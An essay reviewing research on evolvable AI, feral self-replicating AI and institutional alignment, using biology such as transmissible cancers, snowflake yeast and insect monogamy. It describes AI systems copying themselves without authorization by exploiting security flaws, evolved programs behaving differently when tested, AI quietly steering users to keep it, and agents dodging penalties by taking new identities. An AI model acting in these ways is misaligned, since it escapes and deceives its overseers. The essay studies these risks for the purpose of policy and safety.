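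Competition might still leave people without a choice, as Hendrycks expected. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite competition, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. For example, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can go wrong in more ways than a reactor because it has many more uses, and that engineers understand much less of how it works. They think this makes AI harder to regulate but gives selfish systems no advantage. That is probably right where buyers and regulators can recognize selfish behavior, but an AI system that quietly steers its users toward keeping it is much harder to recognize than a plane crash.

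### Breeders and ecosystems

Szathmáry addressed the question in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), written with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher. The paper is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* quotes Szathmáry warning of a new transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

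Programmers have bred software for decades. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarizes several newer cases from the paper. Some researchers vary the prompts they give a language model and keep those that produce the best answers. The AutoML-Zero project evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In all these cases, people decided what counted as success.

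The ecosystem scenario has so far existed only in closed experiments. More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no goal. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs spread first because they copied faster. Parasites evolved next, which could reproduce only with the help of other programs. Hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Later, some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them.

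Ray supplied a program that could copy itself, but Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs and no copying rule. The programs mutated and interacted in pairs, and solving a mathematical problem correctly let a program interact more often. Self-copying programs still arose, along with the ability to solve the problems. The experiment was partly a breeder scenario, because Richards chose the problems, and partly an ecosystem, because nobody chose which programs reproduced.

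Modern systems can be equally hard to classify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving toward an ecosystem. It stores a collection of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents improve at programming, and so at modifying themselves. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, two standard sets of programming problems. An agent has descendants only if it does well by a human standard, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

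The three researchers also doubt that a breeder scenario would last. Farmers select cattle for milk and corn for large ears, and neither trait helps the cattle or corn escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. There is also no single breeder in control of the whole process. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its models may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Publishing a model's weights adds many more possible breeders.

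Boudry replies that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and their crops and dogs did not become wild. A model bred by criminals might do great harm, but the harm would come from the criminals' aims. Boudry also argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, since decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control.

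The chess example shows that ability doesn't create a motive, but a variant doesn't need a motive to spread. If some copies of a system are better at getting more copies made, and nobody removes them, they will become more common. Skill at writing software or persuading people might help a system do this, though skill at chess doesn't. The spread of such variants therefore depends largely on whether they ever reach a place where nobody removes them, and having many breeders, as Boudry describes, doesn't guarantee that they won't.

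### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Organisms mostly have to wait for useful mutations, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list several ways in which AI could avoid the wait. A language model could work out what a system needs to survive and write the code for it, so that variation comes from design. A system could also pass on what it has learned, whereas an athlete's children do not inherit the effects of training. And AI lineages could take parts from one another. Developers already merge the weights of several models into one and share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's abilities. Bacteria similarly pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated species.

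Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of these processes in a mathematical model. In each generation, the environment rewards one of two actions, and anyone who takes the other leaves no offspring. If action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest over many generations when a fraction *p* of its members take it. A lineage in which a fraction *f* take it loses this much logarithmic growth per generation:

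*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.8 and a lineage splits evenly between the two actions, the formula gives 0.193, so the lineage falls behind the ideal one by about 18% per generation. If members cannot change their inherited behavior, the population improves only as the ideal lineage spreads. That lineage would need about 72 generations to match the numbers of the even-split one if it started at one in a million, and about 108 if it started at one in a billion.

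Inherited learning removes this dependence on rare variants, because every lineage can improve. Adaptation is faster still with self-directed search, in which agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. On easy problems, each tenfold increase in the number of variants can add about the same amount to the rate of improvement, but on hard problems the gain levels off. Lo and Zhao find that self-directed search is fastest, followed by inherited learning and then natural selection alone, provided that learning is effective enough.

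Boudry and Friederich draw the opposite conclusion from the same features, arguing that designed changes and borrowing between lineages make AI evolution less Darwinian, so natural selection has less influence on the outcome. The two views are compatible because the first is about how fast AI changes and the second is about what it changes toward. But changes directed by intelligence can still lead to bad results. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that test their variants against the wrong standard keep improving by that standard while their real performance stays below the best possible, and testing more variants only makes them reach the wrong behavior sooner.

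### Control over replication

Because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve quickly, they want to control its reproduction. Their main remedy is to require human approval before an AI system can deploy itself or set itself up on a new computer. They would also treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, recording where each came from and reviewing it before others build on it. Licenses, staged releases and routine tests for deception would make harmful variants less likely to spread.

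They want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction, because partial control can make matters worse. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and weak controls on AI could similarly favor the variants best at evading them. This argument applies fully only to systems that already copy themselves. If people make every copy, a variant that evades one control still has no descendants, unless it deceives the people who choose which systems to copy. Complete control also seems unachievable for models whose weights are already public, and the practical aim would be to stop these models from acquiring their own computers.

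An AI lineage that escaped would be a new Darwinian population, but this alone would not be a transition in individuality, since no separate units would have joined. The April paper uses Szathmáry's broader idea of a transition and cites teams of AI agents that are starting to work as larger units. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. He thinks a symbiosis that created a new kind of individual from humans and machines would definitely count. The three researchers are also cautious, noting that humans still maintain AI systems and that company policies limit open-ended evolution.

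### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry made the case for domestication in a short commentary in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) began their *Reply to Boudry* by arguing for precaution. They cited the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

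Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that such precaution ignores the harm of going without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more burning of fossil fuels and tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Boudry would make an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but leaves open whether AI is one. That question matters little for self-replicating agents, because few of the expected benefits of AI require systems that spread without permission. A ban on releasing them would therefore sacrifice few benefits, and Boudry supports one. The disagreement matters more for licensing or limits on AI development as a whole, where the lost benefits could be large.

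Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about testing. They argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, or phenotype, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument, because developers copy a single model so widely. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. A test of 100,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a billion uses would then produce about a thousand disasters, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one bad dog. Selection can also make behavior during a test a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. When Richards penalized computation, programs more often evolved to stop early during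 the test but keep running when they had a chance to copy themselves. The programs had no intention to deceive, but an observer who saw only the test would have missed the copying.

Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so without authorization by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could make an ecosystem possible. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that self-replicating AI may arrive soon, but describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

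Copying is only one of the conditions for evolution. The copies would also have to survive, vary and pass on their differences for many generations before anyone removed them. Boudry's case is now strongest on these other conditions, since nobody has shown a population of AI agents meeting them outside a controlled setting. People can no longer rely much on AI agents being unable to copy themselves, so more depends on security and on how quickly unauthorized copies are found and deleted.

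In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been domesticated for its entire history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to come from influenza.

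### Cancers that outlived their hosts

Boudry's point about history is weaker than it looks, because a lineage can escape after a very long time under control. Several thousand years ago, cells from a dog's tumor passed to another dog during mating. Their descendants have spread from dog to dog ever since and now live on several continents. Tasmanian devils spread the cells of two cancers by biting each other, and the cells of some shellfish cancers travel through seawater. The ancestors of all these cells had been parts of animal bodies for more than half a billion years. To become parasites, the cells needed only mutations, selection inside one body and a way to reach another, not a long history of independent life.

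Almost every tumor dies with the animal it grew in, because its cells cannot reach another animal or the next animal's immune system destroys them. This supports Boudry's view that escape is unlikely in any one case. An escaped AI system would similarly need computers to run on, a way to pay for them or steal access, and a way to avoid deletion. But unlike cancer cells, which can already divide, a model's weights do nothing until someone or something runs them. The dog tumor has also replaced its mitochondria several times with those of its hosts, much as an AI lineage might borrow software.

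Both sides agree that feral AI, meaning AI that reproduces without human supervision, would be dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous it would become. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI helps to fight feral AI. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and viruses often become milder. The evidence from transmissible cancers is mixed. Dogs often recover from theirs, but those of Tasmanian devils are usually fatal and have cut some populations by more than three quarters, although the species survives.

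Parasites may also be a poor guide to AI, because a parasite declines along with its host. An AI lineage that needed people to run its power stations would be in the same position, but one that could maintain its own machines would compete with people for resources and wouldn't decline with them. Boudry acknowledges that human competition helped drive many large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. That is reasonable as long as the domesticated systems remain at least as capable as the feral ones and people can still tell them apart.

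### Thresholds for evolvable systems

The words "breeder" and "ecosystem" don't tell a regulator when one has turned into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess the whole system around a model, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

1. It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions.
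3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales, user engagement or success at evading controls.
5. It has access to an outside environment, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

A chatbot with no memory or tools would have few of these properties, even if it were extremely intelligent, while a weaker agent that saved its own notes, rewrote its tools and could rent servers might have all five. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of the agents' prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Before releasing an agent, developers would also have to show that it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, that they could revoke each variant, and that the agent would still shut down on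 command in unfamiliar conditions.

This is better than arguing about whether AI is domesticated, because both sides could check the answers. But it is less of a measurement than the word "threshold" suggests, because Rana and Singh don't explain how to score the five properties or how much of each would be too much. A limit on replication would be easier to enforce than one on selection, since every commercial product faces some selection from its market.

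### What a separate lineage would mean for integration

Domesticated AI has no evolutionary interests of its own to bring to a partnership. Its design may serve its owners at its users' expense, but that conflict is between people. An AI lineage that reproduced independently would have such interests, making it a better candidate for an egalitarian transition but also more dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, like Boudry, want to prevent such a lineage from arising. Preventing it would rule out Rainey's replicating route.

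If they fail, dependence on humans might still keep such a lineage cooperative. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages that can use resources either to help humans or to make more copies of themselves. If help only makes humanity richer, every lineage benefits but only the helpful one gives up resources, so selection favors the others. Helping is an advantage only if humans reward the lineages that do it. In the model, humans can do this by restoring helpful lineages first after a failure that strikes many copies of a system at once, so helping works as a kind of insurance. Under some conditions the result resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the reward in place of relatedness.

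The insurance can lose its value. Identifying helpful AI takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people may stop doing it. AI lineages may also become so numerous that each receives little human help, or they may learn to repair themselves. Lo and Zhao find that above a certain level of self-repair, selection favors AI that gives humans no help, even if people identify the helpful systems perfectly.

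## The case that institutions can align humans and AI without a new individual

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages help people only while people reward the helpful ones. Norms, contracts and courts have long worked similarly among people, rewarding cooperation and penalizing cheating so that strangers trade, lend and work together while each remains a separate person who can have children independently. Some researchers therefore see human society as a better precedent for living with AI than the complex cell or the beehive.

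This view is right only if human society is not itself becoming a larger individual and the institutions that hold it together also work on AI agents. Biologists disagree about the first condition, but the second is more doubtful.

### Whether human society is becoming an individual

The case for a human transition begins with the growth of societies. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) traces how the largest political units grew over the past 12,000 years and compares their growth with the growth of bodies and insect colonies.

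| Society | People in the political unit | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribes | hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, Mesopotamia, over 5,000 years ago | about 90,000 | more than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | 0.9 to 1.6 million | more than 60 |
| Roman Empire | tens of millions | several hundred |
| Largest modern states | over 1 billion | thousands |

Members of a hunter-gatherer band had most of the skills they needed to start a new band elsewhere. A small group from a city-state lacked most of the skills to start another city-state, because each member knew only part of what a city required. Carmel concludes that people have been almost inseparable from society since the first cities, and proposes that a transition in individuality is under way. If so, we would expect societies to increasingly regulate their members, meet their basic needs and win disputes against them.

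But people depend on society in general more than on any particular one. A person can emigrate, whereas a liver cell cannot leave one body and join another. Under the stricter definition, a transition has occurred only if breaking up the group would stop its members from reproducing. States often collapse, as Carmel notes, but their people mostly go on having children under the next government.

Specialization also developed in an unusual order in human societies. In bodies and insect colonies, the first division is between parts that reproduce and parts that don't. It appears in groups of hundreds, and other kinds of specialization come much later. Human societies already had specialized trades when they numbered a few thousand people, but reproductive specialization has not appeared even among billions. Carmel's explanation is that societies can become more complex when people change their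 behavior, without some groups outbreeding others. That may be true, but selection among reproducing groups made bodies and colonies into individuals.

*Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition* (Stearns, 2007) raised the possibility that humans began such a transition and then stopped. According to *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023), Stearns thought it may have stalled when the boundaries between groups became fuzzy. Carmel adds that, in Stearns's account, people became loyal to many groups at once.

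The first of McShea's four reasons for doubt is that human groups overlap. Cells sit inside tissues and tissues inside organs, but a person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a school board whose memberships only partly overlap. Selection can turn a group into an individual only if the group is already distinct.

McShea's second reason is that human societies compete mostly by persisting or spreading, and most have probably left no daughter societies. One variant can replace another by lasting longer, as when a single-celled organism survives hard times in a protective cyst, by growing faster, as when one aspen clone spreads across a hillside, or by leaving more offspring. Only reproduction tests many variants at the same time, which is why biologists credit it with producing complex adaptations.

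The other two reasons concern the members. In many ant species, workers have bodies suited to one task and keep that task for life, but people can change jobs. Members of larger individuals also tend to lose some of their own parts. Animal cells have fewer internal structures than free-living cells, and some worker insects have no ovaries. Human brains have probably shrunk somewhat over the past few thousand years, but human anatomy shows no loss on that scale.

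McShea calls these judgments impressionistic, because nobody has measured how often societies reproduce or how separate they are. The paper leaves open whether an unfinished transition is under way or whether humans reached a higher level by a route of their own. This position is milder than the outright denial that Carmel and colleagues report in their introduction to the collection.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers societies' inability to reproduce a decisive reason not to count them as new individuals. People may become inseparable from their society even if the society cannot reproduce. Nejad Kourki also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who looked for competing groups among foragers and found no good candidates. Bands exchanged members so freely that they differed little, and larger groups that shared a language did not act as units.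 Some researchers propose that bundles of cultural traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, are the new individuals. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like traits of a group than individuals.

The skeptics seem right about reproduction, the point that matters most for AI. If they are, millions of strangers have learned to cooperate without becoming parts of a new individual.

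### Why societies do not reproduce like beehives

Rainey thinks humans alone will almost certainly not form a new individual. A honeybee colony produces new colonies that resemble it, because they descend from a single queen. Societies have no such offspring. Rainey compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain, where one population expands at the other's expense. Political and religious ideas can also spread between societies, but this doesn't mean the societies themselves reproduce.

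A government could in principle force them to. It would have to assign everyone to a group, allow people to have children only within their group, and forbid them to move. It would then split each group that met some standard, such as a certain size, and let the new groups replace those that fell short. Rainey calls such rules "draconian". Even then, a new group might not resemble its parent, because both would be mixtures of different people.

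Hamilton's rule implies that these groups would have little cohesion at first. If officials assigned unrelated people at random to groups of 100, only about 1% of the variation would lie between groups, so *r* would be 0.01. An act that helped everyone in the group equally would then spread only if its total benefit were more than 100 times the actor's loss, which means the actor's own share of the benefit would have to exceed that loss. Acts that left the actor worse off overall would depend on enforcement.

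In the red–blue model, communities learned to hold together without outside enforcement. Rainey sees almost no chance that human groups would do the same. A group would have to evolve a human equivalent of the queen, with one line reproducing and everyone else working for it, which Rainey considers horrific from the standpoint of people today.

### How institutions make cooperation pay

Institutions can make cooperation worthwhile among unrelated people by changing what each person gains or loses. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, argue that the ability to negotiate rules was a key cause of the shift from small groups of kin and acquaintances to societies of strangers. When rules succeed, people enforce them without outside help because they benefit both from following the rules and from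 punishing those who break them. Powers and colleagues call the result a major transition, but the mechanism works through each person's own interests and doesn't require a new individual.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each receives a jail term:

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
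|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 year | 3 years |
| Defect | 0 years | 2 years |

Defecting saves a player one year in prison whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and serve two years each, although they would have served one each if both had cooperated. Harré adds a penalty of λ*k* years for each defection, where *k* is the number of times that player has already defected and λ sets the severity. When λ*k* exceeds 1, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is zero for the first defection, 0.4 years for the second, 0.8 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth, so the fourth adds more time than it saves.

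Penalties that rise with repeated offenses are one of eight principles the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that successfully managed shared resources. They can work between strangers if someone can keep count of each player's defections.

### Proposals for AI institutions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose building institutions of this kind for AI. They helped organize the working group on symbiogenesis, but this proposal doesn't depend on humans and AI merging. They expect advanced intelligence to consist of many people and AI agents interacting, not a single mind that surpasses everyone.

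They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger social groups, then from language, and later from writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how they affected the whole economy. They also cite their own research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. This text often resembles a debate among several points of view, which helps the models solve hard problems.

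Developers commonly align models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which people and AI agents fill defined roles, like the judge, attorneys and jury in a courtroom. AI systems would also check one another. For example, a labor department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

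Evans and colleagues offer no evidence that such institutions would work. Their historical examples don't settle whether intelligence will remain plural, because they all involved minds that nobody could copy. Their system of checks also needs auditors that fail independently. If three auditors each miss a random 10% of faults, together they miss only 0.1%. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, together they still miss 10%. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of mixed human–AI populations usually treat agents as independent, but real agents may coordinate on behalf of the companies that own them.

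Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) apply transitions theory to groups of AI agents in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They want to make AI more inventive, not to govern it, but they describe a tradeoff that matters for both goals. In their account, a larger individual directs its parts by controlling what they experience. Intelligent parts may be more useful, but simple ones are easier to control, and parts have repeatedly become simpler during transitions.

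Human culture has so far been an exception, in that it has produced no discrete superorganism and people move freely between overlapping groups. Institutions direct people's efforts through reputation, punishment, pay and shared stories, while leaving them capable of many kinds of work. This suggests a group of highly capable AI agents would need something like institutions, while simpler agents might work together more like cells, with less capacity to come up with new ideas.

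Harré considers how institutions might evolve inside companies that use AI. Companies adopt different rules, and a set of rules spreads if its success, *V*, is above average:

*V* = α × (average human payoff) + β × (average AI payoff) + γ × (covariance of the two) − cost

The covariance is high when people and AI systems tend to do well together, and the cost includes monitoring and enforcement. The weights α, β and γ determine whose interests the rules serve. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, and a new rule raises the AI payoff by 1 and lowers the human payoff by 3. If nothing else changes, *V* rises by 0.2 and the rule spreads, even though it leaves people worse off. Competition between companies therefore doesn't guarantee institutions that are good for people.

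Harré also extends Price's equation with separate terms for people, AI systems and the interactions between them. Price's derivation doesn't produce these interaction terms, so the extended equation is more useful as a list of things to measure than as an exact account of change.

There is some evidence that machines can help people cooperate. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped people in a network coordinate. They also cite models in which a few agents that always cooperate are enough to keep cooperation stable. But those bots followed a fixed program, whereas modern AI agents can adapt to the rules they face and may find ways around them.

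### What AI agents lack

Unlike nonhuman animals, AI agents can discuss and negotiate rules in language. Powers and colleagues count language among the abilities that people needed to form institutions. But human institutions also rely on lasting reputations, people with something to lose, and some balance of power and speed between the parties.

Reputation works because a person has one body and one past. An AI agent can split into copies, give them separate tasks and recombine the results, as Evans and colleagues describe. In Harré's game, an agent that took a new name after each defection would keep *k* at zero and save a full year every time. With λ at 0.4, an agent can save at most 1.8 years under one name: 1 from the first defection, 0.6 from the second and 0.2 from the third. Taking a new name would therefore have to carry a penalty equivalent to more than 1.8 years to make abandoning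 the old one pointless. Platforms could require registration or a deposit, but they would have to maintain each agent's identity themselves.

A model's record can be more informative than a person's because a fault found in one instance may also be present in millions of others. But instances differ in their instructions, memories and tools, and an update can change how all of them behave while the model keeps its name. A useful record would have to cover the model's version and the company that deployed it.

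Evans and colleagues think an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. They point out that a courtroom works whoever the judge is. But a court also needs a way to remove a corrupt judge or disbar a dishonest lawyer. The threat of removal or disbarment works because judges and lawyers usually want to keep their careers.

It is unclear what an AI agent would lose if it were penalized. It owns nothing unless someone gives it money or an account, and shutting down one instance leaves the others running. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, but retraining changes its behavior directly, whereas deterrence works only if the agent expects a loss and acts to avoid it. Harré expects that AI systems that plan ahead will avoid penalties, and some may, if their training has made them treat penalties as losses. But institutional alignment would then depend on the training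 of individual models, which it was supposed to supplement.

The companies that make or use AI agents do have assets, reputations and legal standing to lose, and courts already fine them. If these companies are held responsible for what their agents do, existing institutions can control much of the agents' behavior indirectly. This is probably the most useful part of the human precedent for current AI systems. This approach fails when nobody can trace an agent to an owner, or when the damage is far greater than the owner could pay.

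Other rules work even if the offender doesn't fear punishment. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, and trading firms cap the positions their algorithms can take. Harré calls these measures graduated sanctions, but a trading halt stops all traders, whether or not they did anything wrong, and would stop even a program with no interests. Spending limits, restricted access and required human approval could constrain AI agents in the same way, and seem more promising than threats of punishment.

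Such limits can also take effect as fast as the agents act. Harré estimates that AI systems adapt within milliseconds, people within days or weeks, and institutional rules over months or years. This overstates how quickly most deployed models learn, because their weights usually stay fixed between updates, but the models can still act very quickly. An agent that took one action per second would take about 2.6 million in the month a committee might need to change a rule.

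People currently control the hardware and can shut agents down, though a few companies hold much of this control. That could change if AI systems did most of the work and much of the enforcement. According to Powers and colleagues, a rule lasts when the people who punish violations also gain from it, and people have little reason to punish a party they cannot do without.

Institutions can survive great inequality, but then they tend to serve the stronger side. Harré cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between inclusive institutions, which spread economic opportunity widely, and extractive ones, which concentrate benefits in an elite. People could therefore keep their courts and contracts but lose the power to make them work for them.

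## Whether humans and AI systems share a fate

A penalty makes those who cause harm lose more than they gain. Shared fate can do the same without anyone having to notice or punish the harm. The genes in a liver cell reach the next generation only through the eggs or sperm of the same body, so a mutation that makes liver cells multiply until they kill the body almost always dies with it. AI agents may have little to lose from punishment, but that would matter less if AI systems could spread only when their users did well.

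### Bodies that start from a single cell

Most familiar animals begin life as one cell, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. All the body's cells descend from that cell and carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. A skin cell that leaves no descendants therefore loses nothing in evolutionary terms if its work helps the body's eggs or sperm, which carry copies of its genes.

The bottleneck also makes it harder for cheating cells to spread across generations. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, consider a mutation that makes some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. The mutant cells may thrive in the body where they arose, but a new body that grows from one of them contains only mutants. Those mutants have no cooperative cells to exploit, so the body does badly against other bodies. When groups form from separate cells that gather, mutants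 can exploit new cooperators in every generation.

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested whether the way groups form affected the evolution of multicellularity. They compared 168 species, of which 149 form clonal groups, where daughter cells stay with their parent, and 19 form groups from cells that gather. Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can no longer complete their life cycle as single cells. None of the five lineages with gathering cells had. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

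Even a little genetic variety seems to matter. In the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, the cells that gather in nature have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet selfish strains can spread by putting more than their share of cells into the spores. The species can still live as single cells.

However, comparing living species can't show what caused the difference. Clonal groups evolved more often in water and gathering groups more often on land, so the environment might be responsible. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* by building both kinds of group from the same yeast.

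Researchers made the clonal kind, snowflake yeast, by deleting one gene so that daughter cells stay attached to their mothers in a branching cluster. The cluster breaks apart as it becomes crowded. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each piece passes through a one-cell bottleneck simply because of the way the branches grow. In the other kind, floc yeast, cells stick to whatever floc cells they meet.

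Pentz and colleagues kept 20 populations of each kind for 24 weeks. The yeast grew for 24 hours at a time, which favored cells that divided quickly. After each round of growth, only the yeast that sank fastest in a tube survived, which favored large groups. At the end, they made the evolved strains compete with their ancestors.

| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking speed when grown alone, compared with ancestor | 1.3 times | 12 times |
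| Advantage over ancestor during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over ancestor during sinking | 28% | 3%, which could be chance |
| Genetic similarity within groups (0 = random mixing, 1 = clones) | 1 | 0.06 |

Floc yeast had become far better at sinking but gained almost nothing from it in competition, probably because evolved and ancestral cells stuck together in the same flocs, so the ancestors sank just as fast. Floc yeast adapted mainly as cells, by dividing faster, while snowflake yeast adapted mainly as groups. This is good evidence that clonal growth itself makes selection on groups effective, though 24 weeks is too short to show that it leads to complex bodies.

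Animals can also go a long time without a bottleneck. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, buds off many-celled offspring every few days and reproduces sexually only occasionally. Some laboratory strains of flatworm have reproduced only by splitting in two for decades, and they seem to function as well as sexual strains. Howe and colleagues suggest that even a rare bottleneck may be enough to control selfish cells.

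### Insect societies founded by one pair

In insects, lifelong monogamy has an effect similar to the single-cell bottleneck, because it makes a queen's daughters as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring. According to Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis, permanent worker castes evolved only under this condition.

Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, collected mating records for 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants, and used a family tree of the species to infer how their ancestors had mated. The records covered eight of the nine origins of eusociality in this group. In all eight, the ancestral queens had most likely mated with a single male.

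Many queens, including those of honeybees, now mate with several males. Hughes and colleagues found high levels of multiple mating only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate and reproduce sexually. So monogamy seems to have mattered only while permanent societies were forming, because by the time multiple mating lowered relatedness, the workers could no longer leave and found their own colonies.

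The eight matching origins are weaker evidence than they seem. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that if nearly all early bees, wasps and ants mated once, then the ancestors of the social species would have mated once whether or not that helped sociality evolve. The biologist E. O. Wilson made a related objection in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, noting that the data left out many lineages that never became eusocial. The finding about workers is less open to this objection, because it compares social species with one another.

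Researchers still dispute whether monogamy was necessary for eusociality to evolve. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* describes a model in which eusociality could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, if colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate measured in one living wasp species, however, it could evolve only with single mating. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, rejects another model that allows for multiple mating, arguing that it describes situations that have not occurred in nature. The two positions are close in practice, since both treat monogamy as the usual route to eusociality.

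### Partners that reach the next generation together

Humans and AI systems share no genes, so relatedness cannot give them a shared fate. For partners of different kinds, a shared fate depends on how they pass from one generation to the next. In vertical transmission, a partner passes from parent to offspring and does well only if its host reproduces. In horizontal transmission, it moves between unrelated hosts and can do well even if it harms each of them.

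Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, tested how the route of transmission affects algae that live inside jellyfish and normally benefit them. In one treatment, the algae passed only from parent jellyfish to offspring, and in the other, they spread between jellyfish by infection. The infectious algae evolved to multiply faster inside their hosts and to leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew less and produced fewer offspring. These algae had started to become parasites because their success no longer depended on that of their hosts.

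But Sachs and Wilcox found that the harm was limited by a trade-off between the damage algae did to their hosts and the algae's own success, which may explain why infectious partners often remain helpful. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* lists several helpful partners that spread horizontally, including the algae of corals, the bacteria that live in some squid and the fungi that live with plant roots. Although horizontal transmission removes one reason for a partner to limit its harm, other reasons may remain.

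According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread between hosts, because one that passes only to offspring risks dying out with its hosts. Theory predicts that even a mixture of the two routes reduces harm to the host. As a parasite becomes common, fewer uninfected hosts remain, so it depends more on the offspring of the hosts it already has.

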